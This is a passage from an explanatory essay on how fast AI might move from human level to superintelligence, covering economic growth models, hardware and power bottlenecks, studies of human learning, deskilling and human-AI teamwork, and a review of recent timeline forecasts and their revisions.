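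In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reply to the economists that the temporary gains could still be massive even if regulation or a preference for human-made goods protected large parts of the economy from automation. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything. Economists in this debate usually define explosive growth as more than 30% a year.

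Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a much lower estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They fitted a model to the history of American automation and included "weak links", which are essential tasks that people still do and that improve slowly. Growth accelerates in their model, but output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. RAND's results fall between these and GATE's. In RAND's simulations, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher with AI that can fully replace workers than with AI that only assists them.

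The main disagreement is about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base the pace on past automation, whereas in the GATE model AI can automate most tasks within two decades because automation depends on compute. Past automation is a poor guide if AI can learn almost any job, since earlier machines could not. But Jones and Tonetti's argument is strong as long as much of the work is physical, because nobody has shown that robots will improve as fast as language models have.

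Slow economic growth would not directly stop AI from surpassing people at research, because a company needs chips and money for that, not higher output in every industry. But slow growth would limit how much money investors could put into AI, and chip production has its own bottlenecks.

### Present limits on chips, memory, power and capital

One bottleneck is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. It delivered 44 of them in 2024. Nvidia could double the quality of its designs without more machines, but the number of advanced chips cannot keep growing for long unless ASML and its suppliers expand. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, also has to build factories to house the machines.

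Memory is scarce for similar reasons. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers, citing demand from AI data centres.

Adding chips also does not guarantee more useful computing, because chips lose time moving data. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, cited in the technical paper on Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), found that these delays could severely limit training runs of more than 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will reach 10²⁸ operations around 2027 and 10³¹ around 2032.

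Electricity is plentiful worldwide but often scarce where companies want to build data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. A large data centre can take less time to build than the power lines and plants it needs. If the number of AI chips doubled every year and power use per chip stayed the same, AI would be using 10% to 30% of current electricity, the maximum Forethought gives, in less than seven years.

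Capital could run out even sooner. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion over four years in Stargate, a project to build data centres. If worldwide spending on AI hardware were $500 billion a year and kept growing 2.5-fold annually, it would pass $120 trillion a year after six years, more than the world's current annual output. Growth in spending must therefore slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

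## What happens to human capability meanwhile

The gap between AI and people also depends on what people can do. People can learn from machines that surpass them and achieve more by working with them, but they can also lose, or never acquire, skills they leave to machines. More computing power also helps people collect and process more data. Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately, because computing power also increases the systems' own speed, memory and numbers.

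### Learning from stronger machines

Professional Go players improved little between 1950 and 2016, then improved sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 and looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, and the researchers compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. A move scored higher when the difference was smaller.

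They also identified the first move in each game that departed from all earlier games in the records. Before superhuman programs appeared, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves scored 1.11 points higher than before and other moves 0.60 points higher, which reduced the gap between them to 0.10 points.

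Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but not all of it. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves later in the game also improved, even though 99% of games had already reached a new sequence by move 21. Shin and colleagues had no comparison group without access to AI, so something else may have contributed, but the timing makes AI the most plausible cause.

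Even so, the gap in Go very probably widened. Within two years, AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the version that beat Lee, and nothing suggests that people improved nearly as much.

Studying a program's moves doesn't reveal why it chose them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. They searched the numbers inside its network for patterns that distinguished its preferred lines of play from inferior ones. To test whether each pattern was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. This test eliminated 97.6% of the patterns. They then removed 27.1% of the rest that did not seem specific to AlphaZero's games, which left less than 2% of the original patterns.

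Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, most players would press the attack on the king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
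|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves, and the study had no control group to test this. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

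People can therefore learn at least some of what a superhuman system has discovered. But it took a research project to teach each of four experts three or four ideas, while an engineer could copy AlphaZero's whole network to another computer in minutes.

### Working with stronger machines

Chess players have experimented with teams of humans and computers since the late 1990s. In June 1998, Kasparov played a match in León against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better way of working with it.

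Chess programs once made mistakes that a careful person could find. They have since become so strong that people have little left to correct. In official correspondence chess, players may use programs and have days to think about each move, and nearly all games in its recent world championship finals have been draws.

A simple calculation shows how a person can go from helping a machine to harming its results without getting any worse. Suppose an AI system answers a share a of questions correctly. A person checks its answers, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share m of the right ones. The change in the share of correct answers is

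c · (1 − a) − m · a.

Suppose a person reviewing an AI's answers corrects 80% of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones. If the AI is right 73% of the time, she adds about 20 correct answers per hundred, on net. If it is right 99% of the time, she corrects 0.8 per hundred and spoils about 2, so the AI would do better without her. She stops being useful once the AI's accuracy exceeds c/(c + m), where c is the share of wrong answers she corrects and m is the share of right answers she spoils. In this example, that threshold is about 97.6%.

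*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study in which people worked with AI systems on several tasks. The AI was equally accurate on two of the tasks, but the people were more accurate on one than on the other.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

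Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" analyzes 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects in standard deviations so that results from different kinds of task can be combined. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

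In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The results may therefore reflect a poor way of dividing work more than people's usefulness. The analysis also left out tasks that neither side could do alone, where a team can help most.

Vaccaro and colleagues published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, in October 2026. It covers only generative AI, such as language models, and almost none of its 420 papers were in the first analysis.

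| Comparison | Mostly older AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The intervals overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown, but it has not disappeared with better AI either. One difference is that teams in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task now do significantly better than other teams, though this may not be cause and effect because those experiments also differ in other ways. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it can contain little or nothing about the strongest systems of late 2026.

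Physicians can gain almost nothing from access to an AI that diagnoses better than they do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, although the researchers had written its instructions more carefully than a busy physician might.

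People still add a lot in longer and less well-defined work, such as the research tasks on which OpenAI's agents often needed help. If AI keeps improving, the calculation above suggests that such work will also reach a point where checking every step does more harm than good. People might then contribute more by choosing the goals and separately doing any parts of the work they still do better.

### Skills that fade or never form

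In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to doctors' own skill once they get used to this help. They looked only at examinations done without AI, by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

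The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the doctors were not assigned to AI at random, and that the patients or the season could explain some of the change. Its search found no other direct evidence that medical AI erodes skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

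| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The doctors had not lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their results dropped, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

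The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it seems. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Beginners face a different risk, which is that they may never learn to do what AI already does for them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, to write two short programs with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group that had used AI scored 50% on average and the other group scored 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the programs about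 two minutes sooner, but this difference may have been due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write or repair most of the code typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas scored 65% or more. These subgroups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to learn. Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the task, so they did not measure what people would remember a month later or whether those with AI would catch up with practice.

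All these studies concern present or earlier systems, so applying them to a world after AGI is extrapolation, and they don't all suggest the same outcome. Go professionals had a strong reason to learn from AI because they have to play without it in tournaments. Most employers have no such rule and will let their staff use AI to do the work. Better AI could be an excellent teacher and still leave people with little reason to study.

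Lost skill would also make people worse at checking AI. In the earlier calculation, the AI is right 90% of the time, and a person who corrects 80% of its mistakes adds about six correct answers per hundred. If lack of practice meant she corrected only 30% of them, she would add about one.

### Enhancing people

Some authors hope that people could keep up by becoming more intelligent themselves. One proposal is embryo selection, in which parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose the embryo with the highest genetic prediction of intelligence. The expected gain is

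s · z(n),

where s is the standard deviation of the predictions among the embryos, and z(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. For ten embryos, z is about 1.54.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so choosing the best of ten would add about 11.5 points. Choosing from a hundred would add only about 19, because the expected gain grows slowly with the number of embryos. Real predictions are much less accurate than they assumed. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 points.

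Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection, in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' stem cells and repeat the process for several generations in the laboratory. This could add far more, but as of 2025 scientists had produced working eggs from stem cells only in animals. Whatever the method, the child would still need more than twenty years to grow up and train as a researcher. By comparison, METR's time horizon for AI models rose from seconds to hours in roughly four years.

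Brain–computer interfaces could help adults without a generation's delay. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 partly because he believes a fast connection to computers could let people merge with AI. In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence through better links with computers might be an easier route to superhuman ability than building AI alone.

Brain implants have developed slowly. Neuralink did not implant its device in a person until January 2024, and by September 2025 it had done so in 12 people. So far, such devices mainly restore abilities that patients have lost. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had communicated through implanted electrodes at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary speech.

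A faster connection between brain and computer may not help healthy people much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in around a billion. If so, the main limit is how fast the brain can think. Bostrom made a similar objection in *Superintelligence*, adding that people can already get most of the benefits of a computer through their eyes and fingers, without surgery. An implant that did part of the thinking could avoid this limit, but much of the improvement would come from the AI in the implant.

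Most authors expect human enhancement to progress more slowly than AI. A developer can test a new model thousands of times in a day and discard it if it fails, whereas a trial of a brain implant has to follow each patient for months or years. More capable AI could design better implants or gene therapies, but children would still take just as long to grow up. Enhancement would have more time to catch up if AI progress stalled for a generation or if governments slowed it.

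## The order of events, and forecasts of timing and size

Some authors expect AI to take over programming first, then AI research, and then nearly all other intellectual work within about a year. Others expect AI's effects to take decades to spread through the economy. The forecasts differ because these authors disagree about which mechanisms will act first and what could delay each one.

### From programming to superintelligence

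*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company, gives the best-known fast sequence. Its supplement on the speed of events describes four milestones. A "superhuman coder" does all the company's programming as well as its best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. A "superhuman AI researcher" does the same for all of its research. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is far better at research than any person, and a superintelligence is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Superintelligence here is measured against individuals, so the bar is lower than the one Genewein and colleagues set for ASI.

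They estimated how long people without AI would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how many times faster AI would make algorithmic research. If the speed rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ during work that would take people H years, the work takes

H / ln(m₂/m₁) · (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) years.

The last column of the table applies this formula to their central estimates.

| Milestone | Research speed (people alone = 1) | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Time with AI |
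|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

In total, AI would do 118 years of human research in less than a year. The result depends most on the assumed speeds. If a shortage of chips for experiments kept research from speeding up more than tenfold, the last two steps alone would take over 11 years.

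A commenter on Interconnects, who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible, divides the argument for the first step into two claims. One is that companies are on track to automate research engineering within a few years, or at least have more than a 20% chance of doing so. The other is that people without AI would then need perhaps five more years to automate the rest of AI research. If AI made research five times faster, that work would take one year. But automating programming can speed up research that much only if programming takes up at least 80% of research time, or if AI also helps with the rest.

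The second step requires AI to acquire "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at this. The third step requires skill at AI research to carry over to fields such as medicine and management, where good answers are harder to recognise, so a system could pass the second milestone and still be mediocre at managing a hospital.

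The same group's later *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) forecasts both when these systems will arrive and how quickly later developments will follow. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", which a company has when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model forecasts full automation of programming about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point.

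Chan and colleagues also think AI research may be automated before most other work. AI companies work mostly with digital material, have many clear measures of success and know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Automating this research would give them a large advantage over competitors, so they have good reason to try early.

### Software, factories and the rest of the economy

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the software loop, which is the fastest, to start first, followed by the chip-technology loop and then the chip-production loop. Software can accelerate alone only if research overcomes diminishing returns without more chips for experiments. The chip-technology loop needs AI that can improve designs without years of physical testing. The chip-production loop needs capable robots and owners who will pay for factories years before the factories earn anything.

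The order could stay the same even if the first loop failed to accelerate. Companies would still improve their software before they could build new factories, and those factories would later supply chips to run more AI researchers. Faster growth might then begin years after AI research was automated, once enough new chips had arrived.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: larger systems, new methods, groups of AI systems and recursive self-improvement. They do not commit to an order, and say that the routes may operate in parallel. Progress could continue even if only one kept working. If data ran out, for example, larger groups of agents might still achieve more. A shortage of chips would be harder to work around, since all four routes use computing power.

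They also expect present AI abilities to become cheap and widely available even if the best systems stop improving, a process they call "Cognitive Industrialization". If the best systems do keep improving, they expect a series of large changes in science and society instead of a single change when AGI arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slower sequence, in which researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations change how they work. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the whole factory around electric power, which took decades. The comparison holds only where customers, regulators and organisations set the pace, as they do for a hospital. A company that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to find customers and often doesn't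 have to wait for permission.

AI could therefore become far more capable than people inside a few companies while most workplaces change slowly. Chan and colleagues also say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### How long after human level

A forecast of what follows human-level AI is separate from a forecast of when it arrives. Someone might expect AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a month later, or AGI in 2027 and superintelligence decades after that.

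In the Forethought paper mentioned earlier, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. They define a year of progress as the recent yearly gain from software and computing power together, although only software would improve during the explosion. Both estimates assume that AI can already do all AI research.

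Their model has three main inputs: how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over (2 to 32 times, with 8 in the middle), the returns ratio (0.4 to 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A simpler calculation shows how much the first input matters. Suppose software has been improving 3-fold a year and effective compute 10-fold, and the returns ratio is exactly 1. If software progress becomes s times faster, software improves 3^s-fold in a year, which equals

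log₁₀(3^s) ≈ 0.48 · s

years of earlier progress.

| Initial speed-up | Improvement in software in one year | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9-fold | 1 |
| 8 | 6,600-fold | 3.8 |
| 32 | 2 × 10¹⁵-fold | 15 |

Three years of progress therefore require an initial speed-up of at least 6.3, and ten years at least 21. If the speed-up is equally likely to fall within each doubling between 2 and 32, the chances of reaching those thresholds are 59% and 15%, close to what Davidson and Houlden report. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out changes in speed during the year and the limits of software. For example, if software could improve only a millionfold, ten years of progress would be impossible. Nobody has measured the initial speed-up, so the 60% estimate depends heavily on judgement.

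The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the same period, starting from "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This threshold is far above the median person's abilities. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching it, and 60% within thirty years.

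Respondents to the survey also assessed an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. A little over half thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct. This result is hard to compare with the 10% figure because it concerns the speed of progress, not AI's abilities, and because people may accept an argument more easily than a dated prediction.

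On the forecasting site Metaculus, people predict how many months will pass between "weakly general" AI and superintelligence, defined as AI that can do any task at least as well as the best human in that field. The interval depends heavily on which AI is the starting point. If superintelligence arrived in January 2030, the interval would be 36 months from a weakly general AI in January 2027 but only 12 from a more capable one in January 2029. A change in the median forecast could therefore mean that forecasters expect weakly general AI earlier, without expecting superintelligence any sooner.

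A conditional question can remove part of this difficulty. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten people with a strong forecasting record to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times faster. Someone who answers 50% but gives the condition a 20% chance is predicting a 10% chance that both will happen. With 18 participants, such a study is more useful for finding where experts disagree than for establishing the probability.

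### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that changed several forecasts. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

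Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used the report to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This figure matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3, for which the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution.

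They stress that progress 1.7 times faster is much more significant than employees who are 1.7 times more productive. If labour and compute have equal weight in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, employees would have to become 1.7² ≈ 2.9 times more productive to make research 1.7 times faster with the same chips.

Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

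| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's share of Anthropic's work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

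The last method simulates many futures and discards those that don't match METR's estimate. Even under the most aggressive assumptions, fewer than 4% had a speed-up that large by November, so the February date comes from a small minority of the simulated futures. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the remaining futures.

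After considering all the methods, every member of the team thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. Together, these arrival dates imply a short interval between the two. For example, suppose someone gives the first a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the second a 50% chance, and the second can't arrive without the first. If the first does arrive by then, the second has a 5 in 7 chance of arriving by then too.

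The methods agree less strongly than they seem to, because several rely on data from the same company, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the final forecast. If the missing evidence turned out to be weak, several of the estimates would change together. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

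Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies did not slow down and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought forecasters should have made a large part of the revision months earlier, based on what AI companies were already reporting.

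Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam and METR may disagree partly because they measure different things. METR estimates how quickly Anthropic's systems improve on clear tests, while Naam looks at messier work and uses little or no Anthropic data. Both could be right, but if AI research is mostly messy work, Naam's evidence is a stronger reason for doubt.

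### Stating uncertainty

Changing one input can greatly alter even a forecast that uses a simple method. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They note that METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every three months, compared with about every seven months earlier. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and projects it to June 2028.

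| Doubling time | Horizon in June 2028 | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7,700 hours | Almost 4 years |
| 4 months | 1,500 hours | 9 months |
| 7 months | 190 hours | 5 weeks |

The first two rows support the claim about projects lasting months, but the third hardly does. All three are based on a 50% success rate on METR's tasks, so they may also overstate what AI could do in a real research group.

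A full probability distribution gives the most information, because it includes the chance of very early and very late dates. But its width depends on the ranges modellers choose for the inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that people disagree strongly about whether the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and that the answer can vastly change the predictions. They also don't know which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

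The AI Futures Project argued that the trend in task length must reach infinity in a finite time if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. A reader of its blog objected that AI only has to pass the longest task one person could do. If a software engineer works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on engineering, the limit is ten working years. An ordinary exponential trend that starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months would pass that limit in about three and a half years. The objection is convincing for a single engineer but less so for a large organisation, which can take on projects that need thousands of working years.

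To avoid the problem, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to use "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They extrapolate the uplift minus 1, which is the part that AI adds. If uplift is 1.5 and the added part doubles every six months, uplift is 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. The resulting forecast depends mainly on the doubling time and on the uplift that an automated coder would provide. Uplift figures could come from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, but such estimates have been wrong before.

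Medians leave out much of this uncertainty. A forecaster whose median is 2028 thinks the event is as likely to happen after that date as before it, but the median does not show how late it could be. Genewein and colleagues warn that with exponential or faster growth, the median may not be very useful for decisions. For example, if effective compute could grow anywhere from 4.5-fold to 22.5-fold a year, the highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of 125 after three years and about 10 million after ten.

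A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the AI 2027 team wrote theirs because they did not think any good scenario tried to follow events all the way through. Readers can use a scenario to check whether each event could plausibly lead to the next. But the whole story is less likely than any single part of it. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

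Readers often took *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median. Suppose a forecast gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next four years 15%, and all later years together 20%. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but the median falls at the end of 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author compared the scenario to an 80th-percentile case for speed.

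Forecasts expressed in words are harder to interpret. Genewein and colleagues say it "cannot be ruled out" that AI progress will keep accelerating over the next years, which is compatible with a chance of 2% or 60%. Christiano's "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months, quoted in Mother Jones, is not much more precise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found a similar problem in Anthropic's forecast. The phrase "we expect" suggested a probability above 50%, but not all of the company's statements sounded equally confident.

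### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2020, Cotra estimated when training a transformative AI system would become affordable, partly by comparing AI with the brain. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Halving it every two and a half years makes algorithms 16 times more efficient in a decade, while the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues use makes them about 59,000 times more efficient. Readers of Astral Codex Ten have debated how much of the error in her forecast this one assumption explains, and one pointed out that Cotra's revision listed about five changes, none of them simply faster progress in algorithms.

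Some of Cotra's more recent forecasts have also been too cautious. Early in 2026, she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that take people more than 8 hours at least once each.

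AI researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier, with the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence shifting from 2060 in the 2022 AI Impacts survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. The wording of the question affects the date even more than the year of the survey does. Respondents who were asked in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. The dates in the table are not all directly comparable, because they refer to different events.

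| Forecast made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 as Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028 as his median |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (whole team) |

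The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted autonomous coding in 2027 with a later forecast of the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The contrast exaggerates the delay, because 2027 was the scenario's date, not the group's median. Kokotajlo said his group's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start and were now a bit longer still.

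In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why they moved their forecast dates earlier again in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours, exponential growth to three years takes about 69 months at the slower rate and 50 at the faster one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves only another six months, so the change in doubling time matters more.

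*AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts objected that this average came largely from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that by the AI Futures Project's own estimate AI had sped up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later rose above it. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up of research from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate was right.

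Critics of short timelines have also underestimated some developments. The Redwood Research post predicted that AI would speed up engineering at leading companies by perhaps a factor of two by early 2027. If METR is right, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's overall progress, not just its engineering, by nearly that much in November 2026. But the post's main prediction, that events would clearly refute Anthropic's forecast by mid-2027, is still open. Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

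The AI Futures Project's dates moved later by years and then earlier by years in less than twelve months, so it is reasonable to expect another large change in either direction. These revisions do not show that the latest forecast is wrong, because forecasters should change their minds when strong evidence arrives, and an event with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25.

### Deliberate slowdown

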